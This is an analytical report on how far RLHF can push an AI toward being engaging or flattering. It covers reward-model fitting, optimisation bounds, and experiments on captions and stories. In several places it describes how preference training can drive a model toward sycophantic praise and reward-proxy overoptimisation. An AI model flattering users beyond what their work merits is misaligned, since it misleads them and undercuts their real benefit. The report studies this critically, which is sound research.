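# Limits of preference optimisation: can feedback training make an AI arbitrarily engaging or flattering?

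## What feedback training does, and the argument to be tested

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers. Developers fit a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then adjust the system so that its answers score higher with that model. OpenAI made the method prominent with InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022, and Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and others have used it since.

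RLHF doesn't require a definition of the quality that developers want more of, because raters only have to recognise it. That makes it useful for things like tact and tone, which nobody knows how to write down as a rule. But people can also recognise an interesting answer, or a flattering one. This raises the questions of whether feedback training can make an AI system as interesting, engaging or flattering as its developers like, and whether a higher score means the user is any better off.

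Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, still being revised in September 2026) divides the training that follows a language model's initial training into three kinds. Instruction tuning teaches the model to answer questions. Preference tuning, which includes RLHF, shapes style and other qualities that people value but struggle to specify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards covers tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Most recent innovation has been in verifiable rewards, but no program can check whether a comment on a poem is good.

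A user might paste in a poem she has written and ask an assistant what it thinks. A language model trained only on web text may not comment, because it continues the text it is given, and the most likely continuation may be another stanza. After instruction tuning, the model comments on the poem, and feedback training starts from there. Researchers call such a model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. The base policy is the policy before the round of feedback training in question. For this poem, it might usually produce a mixed review, sometimes a blunt one, and occasionally pure praise.

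### Comparing answers

Choosing the better of two drafts is much easier than writing an ideal one. Developers could pay people to write an ideal comment on each of several thousand poems and train the assistant to imitate those comments. But Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's textbook, that good demonstrations are expensive and that for tone or creativity there is often no single correct response. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, and asks which is better. He contrasts this with asking who is president, which has a right answer.

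The base policy writes two comments on the user's poem, and a rater picks one. A rater is anyone whose judgement or reaction is used in training. This is often a paid annotator, but it can be an ordinary user who clicks a thumbs-up. In many recent datasets, another AI model does the judging. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for the comparisons behind InstructGPT.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) treats each piece of feedback as depending on the rater, the examples the rater saw, and random noise. Two raters may disagree about the same pair of comments, and the same rater may choose differently on another day.

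### From comparisons to a reward

A pile of comparisons cannot guide training by itself, because the assistant will go on to write comments that no rater has seen. Developers therefore fit a reward model, which predicts how raters would judge a new answer. It is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the reward. To connect these numbers with the choices of raters, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

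P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between them. If two comments on the poem have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater picks the first is 50%. If the first comment's reward is one point higher, that chance is 73%, and if it is two points higher, 88%.

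Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If a rater prefers a warm comment to a blunt one, the error is 0.31 when the reward model scores the warm comment one point higher, and 1.31 when it scores it one point lower, which leads to a larger correction.

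This formula depends only on the differences between rewards. Adding ten points to the reward of every comment on the poem would not change the predicted choices, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward, as Liu and colleagues point out. A reward of 7 is meaningful only relative to the reward of another answer to the same prompt.

### Training the policy

In the last step, the assistant writes comments on many poems, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring comments more likely. The best-known algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how much a single update can change the assistant's behaviour. The reward model replaces the raters at this stage.

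Developers rarely maximise the reward alone. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for keeping the policy near its starting point. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was fitted on, and without a restraint the policy can collapse into a single high-scoring reply. The usual restraint is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from the base policy. It is the natural logarithm of an answer's new probability divided by its base probability, averaged over the answers that the trained policy gives. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero if nothing has changed. If the trained policy always gave one particular answer, and the base policy gave that answer 10% of the time, the divergence would be about 2.3 nats.

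Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the whole objective as follows:

maximise: average reward − KL divergence / β

The number β is the optimisation pressure. When it is large the penalty is small, and training favours high reward over staying close to the base policy. (Lambert and Rafailov and colleagues use the same letter for the strength of the penalty, so a large β in their formulas means weak pressure.)

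For an idealised policy that can take any shape, this objective has an exact solution:

new probability = base probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying the objective by β and rearranging gives ln Z minus the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution in the formula. The policy does not affect ln Z. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the best possible policy is the one in the formula.

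To illustrate the formula, suppose only three comments on the poem are possible: a blunt critique with reward 0, a mixed review with reward 1, and pure praise with reward 2.

| Policy | Blunt critique | Mixed review | Pure praise | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.80 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 11% | 61% | 28% | 1.16 | 0.18 |
| β = 3 | under 1% | 23% | 77% | 1.76 | 1.32 |
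| β = 5 | under 1% | 4% | 96% | 1.96 | 2.07 |

Under the base policy, one user in ten would get pure praise, compared with about three in four at β = 3. The calculation does not depend on the top-scoring comment being praise. If the raters had favoured blunt critiques, the same formula would have produced a blunt assistant.

Real training only approximates this solution. Shapira and colleagues note that algorithms such as PPO should come close when run nearly to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. Developers also tend to repeat the training, collecting new comparisons of the new policy's answers and using that policy as the base policy for the next round.

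This report also refers to two other procedures. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers from it and shows the user the one with the highest reward. Direct preference optimisation, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the solution above to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, then trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

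### Quality, signal, reward and benefit

Discussions of feedback training often use "what people want" for several different things. Four of them need to stay apart.

The target quality is whatever the developers want more of. In comments on poems, it might be insight, encouragement, or simply being interesting to read.

The signal is whatever gets recorded, such as a rater's choice between two comments, a thumbs-up, the length of the conversation that follows, or the user's return the next day. It always comes from a particular person in a particular situation. An annotator who prefers the warmer of two comments on a poem usually didn't write the poem and has no stake in whether the poet's next one improves.

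The reward is the number that training is designed to raise, normally the reward model's prediction of the signal. It is defined for every possible comment, including a great many that no person has judged. Casper and colleagues stress that a reward model learns from human approval, not from a true rating of how desirable an answer is.

The user's benefit is what makes her life go better, whether or not any signal records it. She might become a better poet, be spared an embarrassing submission to a magazine, or enjoy a kind word at the end of a bad day. Some of these benefits appear months later, and developers never learn of others.

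In an easy case the four agree. A perceptive comment has the quality wanted, the rater picks it, the reward model scores it highly, and the poet is glad of it a year later. They can also diverge at any step. The rater may pick a comment for its confident tone, and the reward model may then give high scores to length or exclamation marks instead of what the rater liked. Even if every earlier step goes as planned, the poet may hear exactly what she hoped to hear and stop revising a poem that needed more work.

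### The argument

With these terms in place, the argument that feedback training can make an AI arbitrarily engaging or flattering has four premises.

1. If people can compare answers for a quality, developers can turn the comparisons into a reward.
2. Training can raise that reward as far as one likes.
3. A higher reward means more of the quality, as people perceive it.
4. People go on responding as the quality rises.

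If all four hold, enough training can make an AI as engaging or flattering as one likes.

Premise 1 is about measurement, and covers how a person's impression becomes a recorded signal and then a number that an algorithm can use. Premise 2 is about optimisation, and depends on whether the reward has a fixed upper limit. Premise 3 moves from numbers back to people, where the argument faces Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it their target. Premise 4 is about psychology. A user may welcome the first compliment on her poem but see through the tenth, in which case the assistant could become more flattering by any outside standard while its effect on her faded.

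Engagement is how much and how often people use a system, so developers can record it from behaviour, without asking anyone for an opinion. Flattery is praise or agreement beyond what the merits warrant. Developers could ask raters to choose the more flattering of two comments, but they can also get flattery without asking for it. If raters who want a helpful comment tend to pick the kinder one, the reward will favour kindness whatever the instructions said.

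Premises like these are older than RLHF. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the ideas behind the method back to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 and Bentham's proposal to weigh pleasures and pains. They list the assumptions it inherited, including that all preferences and goals can be quantified and measured, and that a higher reward corresponds to better behaviour.

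The argument here requires less than either. Premise 1 covers only qualities that people can compare, and premise 3 concerns the quality as people perceive it, which may not be better behaviour. Lambert and colleagues also quote a 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues, who held that learning a reward from people works the same way whatever the user's preferences or ethical outlook, provided there is enough feedback. If that is right, the procedure has no built-in bias towards wholesome qualities, and a developer can use the same tools to build an assistant that keeps people talking or one that tells them the truth about their poems.

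None of the four premises is about whether users benefit. Someone could accept the whole argument and welcome the result, because people would have companions and teachers they never tired of, or be alarmed by it for much the same reason. We would need evidence about a user's life, as well as her ratings, to know whether an assistant she finds ever more engaging or flattering also makes her life go better.

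## Which qualities can be made a training target: the case of interestingness

Premise 1 holds that if people can compare answers for a quality, developers can turn the comparisons into a reward. Read loosely, this is always true, because a reward model will output a number whatever comparisons go in. But the number is useful only if raising it produces answers that people find better in the intended respect. That depends on four conditions:

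1. Agreement: raters agree with each other more often than chance would produce.
2. Variation: the base policy's answers differ in the quality.
3. Prediction: a reward model can predict how raters would judge new answers.
4. Setting: raters make their judgements in the situation where the quality matters.

Training can target a quality even if raters agree only weakly about it. If they split evenly over every pair of comments on a poem, the fitted rewards are equal and training changes nothing. But if 60% of them prefer one comment to another, the Bradley–Terry model gives the preferred comment a reward 0.41 points higher. At β = 5, training then multiplies the odds of that comment over the other by 7.6.

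Variation matters because the formula for the trained policy multiplies each answer's base probability. Suppose the base policy writes a brilliant comment once in a million attempts, and every other comment scores two points lower. At β = 3, training makes the brilliant comment about 400 times as likely, but still only about one user in 2,500 sees it. Repeated rounds of training can raise that share further if raters see enough brilliant comments to prefer them.

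The reward model must predict raters' judgements because it stands in for the raters during training. Interconnects' 2023 newsletter post *Specifying objectives in RLHF* describes the whole method as resting on a proxy, the belief that labellers in a controlled setting want the same things as later users.

The four conditions are harder to meet for interestingness than for politeness, which meets them all fairly easily. Most people recognise a rude comment on a poem, a model trained on web text can write both rude and polite comments, and a stranger will usually agree with the poet about which are rude.

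### Interesting to whom?

How interesting a comment is depends on the reader's knowledge, taste and recent reading as well as on the words. Suppose an assistant tells a user that her poem has the rhythm of a hymn. She may find this fascinating if she had never noticed it. An English teacher who pasted in the same poem would already know, and someone with no taste for metre wouldn't care. The user will lose interest if the assistant makes the same remark about her next four poems.

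A standard reward model takes in only the prompt and the answer, so it gives a comment a single score even when different readers would score it differently. This score can hide strong preferences. Imagine two equal-sized groups of raters. One group picks technical comments on poems over personal ones 95% of the time, and the other picks the personal ones 95% of the time. In the pooled data, each kind of comment wins 50% of the time, so the reward model scores them equally. A reward model fitted to either group alone would score them 2.9 points apart.

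A bland comment can even score highest when neither group likes it best. Suppose each group picks its favourite over the bland comment 80% of the time, but picks the bland comment over the other group's favourite 95% of the time. The bland comment then wins 57.5% of its comparisons with either favourite (the average of 20% and 95%), so it leads by 0.30 points. If the three kinds of comment started out equally likely, training at β = 5 would make 69% of comments bland.

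Even with only three raters, there may be no scale that fits their preferences. Suppose one rater ranks three comments A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single scale can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Each comment wins half of its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters split two to one. Condorcet described the same problem for elections in 1785.

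Most datasets have too few judgements per item to show how often real raters disagree in such ways. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 per item in *Artificial Hivemind*, using 50 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. Each request had 15 answers to rate and 10 pairs of answers to compare. Raters often disagreed, and on some pairs their verdicts were split almost evenly among all the options.

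The team also compared the average human rating with the scores of six leading reward models. The two matched less closely for answers that raters disagreed about, and for answers that raters thought were about equally good. Part of this drop is a statistical effect, since correlations shrink when the items hardly differ. The drop still matters for training because if people like two comments equally and the reward model happens to score one of them a point higher, training at β = 5 multiplies the odds of that comment by about 150.

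### Training on funny captions

Like interestingness, humour depends on surprise and shared knowledge and fades with repetition, but researchers have far more data on it. Each week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. People then rate the entries online as unfunny (1), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3). In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) collected eight years of these ratings, about 284 million in total, for 2.2 million captions to 365 cartoons. The average caption scored 1.2, and even the ten best for each cartoon averaged 1.8, below "somewhat funny".

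The researchers tested how well individuals agree with this crowd. Shown one caption from a cartoon's top ten and one ranked around 1,000th, paid crowd workers picked the higher-ranked caption only about 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A former cartoon editor of the magazine compared groups of ten captions and picked the higher-ranked group 94% of the time. On the same task, crowd workers were right less than 60% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, about 78%.

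One person's verdict on a joke is a poor guide to what others will think, but the crowd's average is stable enough for an expert to predict. If individuals disagree only because their ratings are noisy, averaging removes the noise. For example, a majority of 101 independent raters, each with a 61% chance of picking the better caption, would be right almost 99% of the time. Differences in taste don't average out, because adding raters only gives a more precise measure of the split.

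The team fitted reward models to the votes, and these ranked pairs of captions correctly about 74% of the time. The setting was also good, since the original raters were looking at cartoons for fun. To test whether training on these votes produces funnier captions, the team trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, and had it write ten captions for each of 91 new cartoons. GPT-4 models compared each set with ten human captions from the middle of the ranking, judging both the whole sets and the best caption from each. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that Mistral won and a measure of how much its captions for a cartoon differed in meaning, on which human captions scored about 0.75.

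| Method | Wins, whole set | Wins, best caption | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caption training | 26% | 13% | 0.53 |
| Best-of-n | 36% | 10% | 0.49 |
| RLHF | 25% | 13% | 0.60 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 31% | 30% | 0.71 |

For best-of-n, the team kept the ten highest-scoring captions out of 50. This improved the set as a whole but not its best caption. Perhaps the base policy, Mistral, varied too little to produce an outstanding caption, or perhaps it produced one that the reward model failed to recognise.

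RLHF brought no clear gain, and the researchers had to stop it early because win rates began to fall while the reward was still rising. They suspect that small changes in wording can ruin a joke, and that RLHF drifts towards captions unlike any the reward model was trained on. Direct preference optimisation, which trains only on the human captions, more than doubled the win rate of the best caption. With 91 cartoons, differences of a few points mean little, but this gain is much larger than that.

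Bigger commercial models did much better without any caption training. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus won 88% of the whole-set comparisons with mid-ranking human captions. Against the top ten human captions, GPT-4 Turbo preferred Claude's captions 54% of the time, six crowd workers 34%, and the former editor 1.6%. He found the human captions better phrased and more concise. A developer who relied on the AI judge would have concluded that Claude was about as good as the best human entrants.

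These models are now old. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that a small amount of human preference data can bring language models to expert level at ranking captions. Such models would make better reward models, though ranking captions is a different skill from writing them.

### Training on stories

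*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where members write short stories from a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. The researchers read 50 pairs of stories and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, while many of the losers felt dry or had confusing plots. The winners' qualities are close to what people usually mean by interesting.

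Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, and longer stories tend to get more of them. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the more popular story had appeared later, and balanced the lengths. This left about 44,000 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. Reward models fitted to less carefully filtered votes were less accurate, even with at least nine times as many pairs.

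The best reward model picked the more popular story in 78% of the test pairs. The strongest general-purpose AI judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. Training a reward model to write out its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%, although this kind of reasoning helps in mathematics and programming.

All of these stories were written by people, but feedback training needs a reward model that can judge machine-written stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt. When 46 crowd workers read these pairs, they chose the reward model's favourite 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time, a small margin between the top and bottom of 64 stories. Using the reward model for best-of-n would presumably bring even less improvement, since its pick would then be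 compared with an average story instead of the worst one.

The drop from 78% has several possible explanations. The reward model may be less accurate on machine-written stories, or the 64 stories may have been too similar. The crowd workers may also have had different tastes from Reddit's readers, who skew male, educated and middle-aged and read the forum for pleasure. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but each would mean that a different condition had failed.

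### How the most appealing answer becomes dull

These experiments asked people which of two texts they preferred in a single comparison. But users read many answers from the same assistant, and an answer that wins every comparison can become tedious when repeated. Suppose a reader would give a remark about poetry 10 points for interest the first time and 2 points each time after that, and would give five other remarks 9 points each when new. A rater who judges one remark at a time will always prefer the 10-point remark, so an assistant strongly optimised on these ratings will make it about every poem. Over five poems, the reader gets 18 points of interest instead of the 45 she would have got from the five other remarks, a loss that the comparisons don't measure.

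Raters may also prefer conventional answers. Psychologists have found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for this preference in training data, using 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings in which both answers had the same correctness score. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability that a language model trained only to continue text would give it. More typical answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. This may not be entirely a bias, because helpfulness includes more than correctness, and a fluent answer may deserve a better rating.

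Whatever its source, such a preference narrows the range of answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues treat the reward as the sum of an answer's merit and a bonus for typicality:

reward = merit + α × ln(base probability)

The number α measures how strongly raters favour typical text, and the researchers estimated it at 0.57 with one language model and 0.65 with another. Putting this reward into the formula for the trained policy gives:

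new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + αβ) × e^(β × merit)

Suppose three comments on a poem are equally good, and the base policy produces them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With α = 0.5 and β = 3, the exponent is 2.5, and the trained policy produces them 84%, 15% and 1% of the time. The rarest comment almost disappears, although it is as good as the others. These figures are only illustrative, because the researchers estimated α from the average probability per word fragment, not from the probability of whole answers.

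There is some evidence of such sameness in real systems. Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and described 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, where the maximum is 1. Different models also gave similar answers. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

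Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity of 0.8 means little unless we know how similar two different answers to the same request would be. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, they found that 20% to 32% still exceeded 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported exceeded it roughly two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than it first appeared.

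Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and about 80% of the 750 replies compared time to a river. Writers have used that metaphor since antiquity, so the models may simply reflect human habits. Neither team has a matching set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. The caption study does include human entries, which varied more than any model's, though it compared ten different people with one model.

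Raters' taste is unlikely to be the only cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that when a prompt called for a choice among equally likely options, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. A liking for familiar prose seems unlikely to explain that. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites evidence that training on preferences narrows the range of answers, while the imitation stage before it does not. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's recurring stories about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

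According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the stage at which variety shrinks differs between model families, and some models are more varied than the data they should match. In the caption experiment, direct preference optimisation made the captions more varied, perhaps because the team trained on many different human captions for each cartoon. Feedback training often makes answers more alike, but the choice of training data can prevent this.

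### Personal rewards and rewards for variety

A defender of premise 1 can reply that most of these problems come from using one reward for everybody and judging one answer at a time. Developers could fit a reward model to each person, or give extra reward to answers that differ from one another.

In theory, personal reward models solve both of the aggregation problems above. Fans of technical comments and fans of personal ones would each get a reward that favours the comments they prefer by 2.9 points, and the three raters with cyclic majorities would each get a consistent ranking. But a shared reward model can draw on tens of thousands of comparisons, while a single user might click a feedback button only a few dozen times. An assistant would have to infer her tastes from very little data or ask her about them.

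Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically teach an assistant to ask good questions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes an agent trained to question users about their preferences before helping with a task. On one medical reasoning task, it asked eight simulated or described users the same three questions in the same order, although they included an artist who liked analogies and a researcher who wanted rigour and citations. The agent was a baseline for the method the paper proposes, so its failure shows only that personalisation can go wrong under ordinary training.

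The evidence on variety is more encouraging. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that models can still produce much of the variety that training suppressed if they are prompted differently. They asked for several answers instead of one, each with an estimate of its probability. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and raised human ratings by about a quarter. It also restored about two-thirds of the diversity the model had before post-training.

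Rewarding variety directly is riskier, because a developer has to measure it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Standard measures of diversity rose sharply. The most effective rewordings reduced the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, an increase that could be due to chance. A policy trained to raise such measures might learn to vary its wording more than its ideas.

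The caption experiment suggests another way. Direct preference optimisation on varied human captions improved both the variety and the best caption, without any reward for being different. But the experiment treated each cartoon separately, and five different comments on today's poem won't interest a user who read all five last week. A reward model that accounted for this would need her reading history as an input, and would have to be fitted to judgements from people who had read a similar series of comments.

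## How far training can raise a reward

Premise 2 is that training can raise a reward as far as one likes. The design of a reward model doesn't rule this out, because its final layer can output a number of any size. But a policy gets a high average reward only by giving high-scoring answers, and the base policy may give those very rarely. Training has to make these rare answers common, and the KL divergence measures how far this moves the policy from the base policy.

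### What a given divergence can buy

If the rewards of the base policy's comments on a poem follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, about one comment in 44 scores more than 2σ above the average, and about one in 740 scores more than 3σ above it.

The formula for the ideal policy leads to a limit on the gain. For any policy, β times the average reward, minus the KL divergence, is at most ln Z. Here Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the base policy's answers. For a normal distribution with mean μ, ln Z equals βμ + β²σ²/2. Writing K for the KL divergence and rearranging gives:

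gain in average reward ≤ K/β + βσ²/2

This is true for every positive β, whatever pressure the developers actually used, so the β that makes the right-hand side smallest gives the tightest limit. The first term falls as β grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at β = √(2K)/σ. Each term is then σ√(K/2), and so:

gain in average reward ≤ σ√(2K)

The ideal policy reaches this limit exactly. Training at pressure β moves the bell curve up by βσ² without changing its width, and the resulting divergence is β²σ²/2.

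A normally distributed reward has no ceiling, but doubling the gain takes four times the divergence from the base policy. A gain of 2σ takes 2 nats, 4σ takes 8 nats, and 10σ takes 50 nats. At 50 nats, a typical answer from the trained policy is about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely as it was under the base policy.

In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves the same limit for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The limit depends only on the base policy's rewards and on K, so a better training algorithm cannot exceed it. It also explains the square-root pattern that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured in experiments.

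### Drawing more answers

Best-of-n shows how quickly the returns diminish. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base policy's answers that score lower. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n draws has rank u with density n × u^(n−1), and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the answers that best-of-n keeps. That average is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u, which is −1/n. The result is:

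K = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The table compares the limit with the actual average gain from keeping the best of n normally distributed draws.

| Answers drawn (n) | K (nats) | Limit on the gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13σ | 1.03σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92σ | 1.77σ |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69σ | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 5.06σ | 4.86σ |

Best-of-n comes close to the limit throughout. The first 16 draws raise the reward by 1.77σ, the next 984 add 1.47σ, and the next 999,000 add 1.62σ.

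This expression for K is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers have treated it as exact. If a base policy can give just two comments, each half the time, best-of-n can at most give the better one every time, which is a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The expression is accurate when the policy almost never repeats an answer, as with a long comment on a poem, but it overstates the divergence for short requests that keep getting the same few answers.

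### How much the comparisons can teach

So far the reward could be any number that a reward model outputs. Developers care more about the true reward, meaning the one that would predict raters' choices as well as anything could. They know it only through a limited number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit that includes the number of comparisons, M:

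gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The number p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and it represents how well comparisons carry over between prompts. For example, comparing comments on one sonnet may help with another sonnet, but probably not with a question about tax.

The limit in terms of K follows from applying the argument above to the true reward. The limit in terms of M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The developers have learned nothing about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. They can do no better than pick the highest-scoring of the 2pM answers, or fall back on an average answer if all of them are poor. The highest of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, and the fallback adds one to N.

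With p = 0.001, a dataset of 300,000 comparisons contains about 600 answers that suit a given prompt, and the data limit is 3.58σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise this limit only to 4.17σ. A gain of 10σ would take more than 10²⁴ comparisons.

A developer can make K much larger by weakening the penalty that keeps the policy near the base policy. Suppose the base policy writes a particular 200-word comment with probability e^−200, and training makes the assistant give that comment every time. K is then 200 nats, which would allow a gain of 20σ. But with 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the gain in true reward still cannot exceed 3.58σ. The data limit is the tighter of the two once K passes 6.4 nats, roughly the divergence of best-of-1,600. Above that, the reward model's score can keep rising, but the extra points don't reflect anything it learned from the raters' comparisons.

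Aouad and colleagues also show that when K and M are large, developers can achieve at least 1/√2 (about 71%) of the maximum gain. They can do this by choosing about √(2M) answers, having raters compare every pair, and favouring the highest-ranked answer that suits the prompt.

The weakest assumption in the proof is that each answer's reward is an independent draw, so that comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise. If readers always preferred the warmer of two comments, a reward model would need only a few thousand comparisons to learn this and apply it to comments no rater had seen. For a simple trait like warmth or praise, the true limit could be much higher than the formula gives.

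### Testing the data limit

Aouad and colleagues' experiment is useful because its reward models did have to generalise. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the raters, so the researchers could look up the true reward of any answer. They had a small language model write 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users, and the 70-billion-parameter model compared the answers in pairs. They then fitted reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

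For the test, the language model wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers used each fitted reward model to pick the best of n answers, for values of n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average true reward each model reached.

This peak grew very slowly with M, the amount of data. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The pattern was much the same when the researchers used the formula for the ideal policy instead of best-of-n. It also held when random errors in the judge's choices changed about a third of the labels, although the fit fell to about 95%.

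The experiment can hardly separate √(ln M) from plain ln M, which explained 99.0% of the variation, because the two curves have almost the same shape over this range. For the larger reward models with error-free labels, √(ln M) fitted significantly better, but with noisy labels and the smallest reward model, ln M was slightly ahead. On either curve, each tenfold increase in data brings no more improvement than the previous one did. However, the judge was a model, and the researchers only selected or reweighted answers that the language model had already written, rather than training a policy.

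### Heavier tails and fixed ceilings

Mroueh shows that if high rewards are somewhat more common than a normal distribution implies, the limit gains a second term proportional to K. If rewards follow an exponential distribution, for example, best-of-1,000 sampling raises the average reward by 6.5σ, compared with 3.2σ under a normal distribution. Best-of-1,000,000 raises it by 13.4σ, compared with 4.9σ. Training therefore has more room to improve a base policy whose responses are usually dull but occasionally extraordinary than one whose responses are reliably decent. But if the unusually high scores come from errors in the reward model, the extra reward doesn't benefit the user, as the next section discusses.

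Other rewards have a fixed maximum. A rate of likes cannot exceed 100%, and the readers who rated cartoon captions could not give more than 3. Suppose 10% of the base policy's comments on poems would earn a thumbs-up, and a perfect reward model could identify them. Best-of-16 would earn a thumbs-up 81% of the time, and best-of-50 would earn one 99.5% of the time, leaving at most half a percentage point to gain.

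This refutes premise 2 if the reward is the like rate itself, but it matters less if developers derive the reward from comparisons between answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward has no upper limit, even though the win rate can't exceed 100%. An answer whose reward is 3 points higher than another's wins 95% of the time, and one whose reward is 10 points higher wins 99.995% of the time.

Near that ceiling, though, developers learn very little from raters about how to improve the policy further. Beirami and colleagues prove that an answer chosen by best-of-n beats a fresh draw from the base policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time. For n = 1,000 this is 99.9%, so raters comparing such answers with the base policy's would almost always prefer the best-of-n answer. Developers can avoid this problem by having raters compare the new policy's answers with each other, which resets the win rate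 to 50%.

### Starting again from the new policy

Repeating the training seems to get round the limit, because each round starts from a new base policy and the penalty restarts from zero.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied repeated retraining when the reward stays the same. They had in mind image generators such as Midjourney, which offers users four pictures and lets them pick one to enlarge. The chosen pictures spread across the web and become training data for later models. If people choose among very many candidates, t rounds of retraining have the same effect as one round of feedback training from the first policy at t times the pressure.

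For the three comments on the poem, five rounds at β = 1 produce the same policy as one round at β = 5, and that policy gives pure praise 96% of the time. The average reward starts at 0.80 and rises by 0.36, 0.34, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.06 in successive rounds. It cannot exceed 2, the reward for pure praise. Ferbach and colleagues prove that when the first policy's rewards have a maximum, the average reward approaches it and the variation in reward disappears. The improvement depends on that variation, so progress slows as the rewards become more equal.

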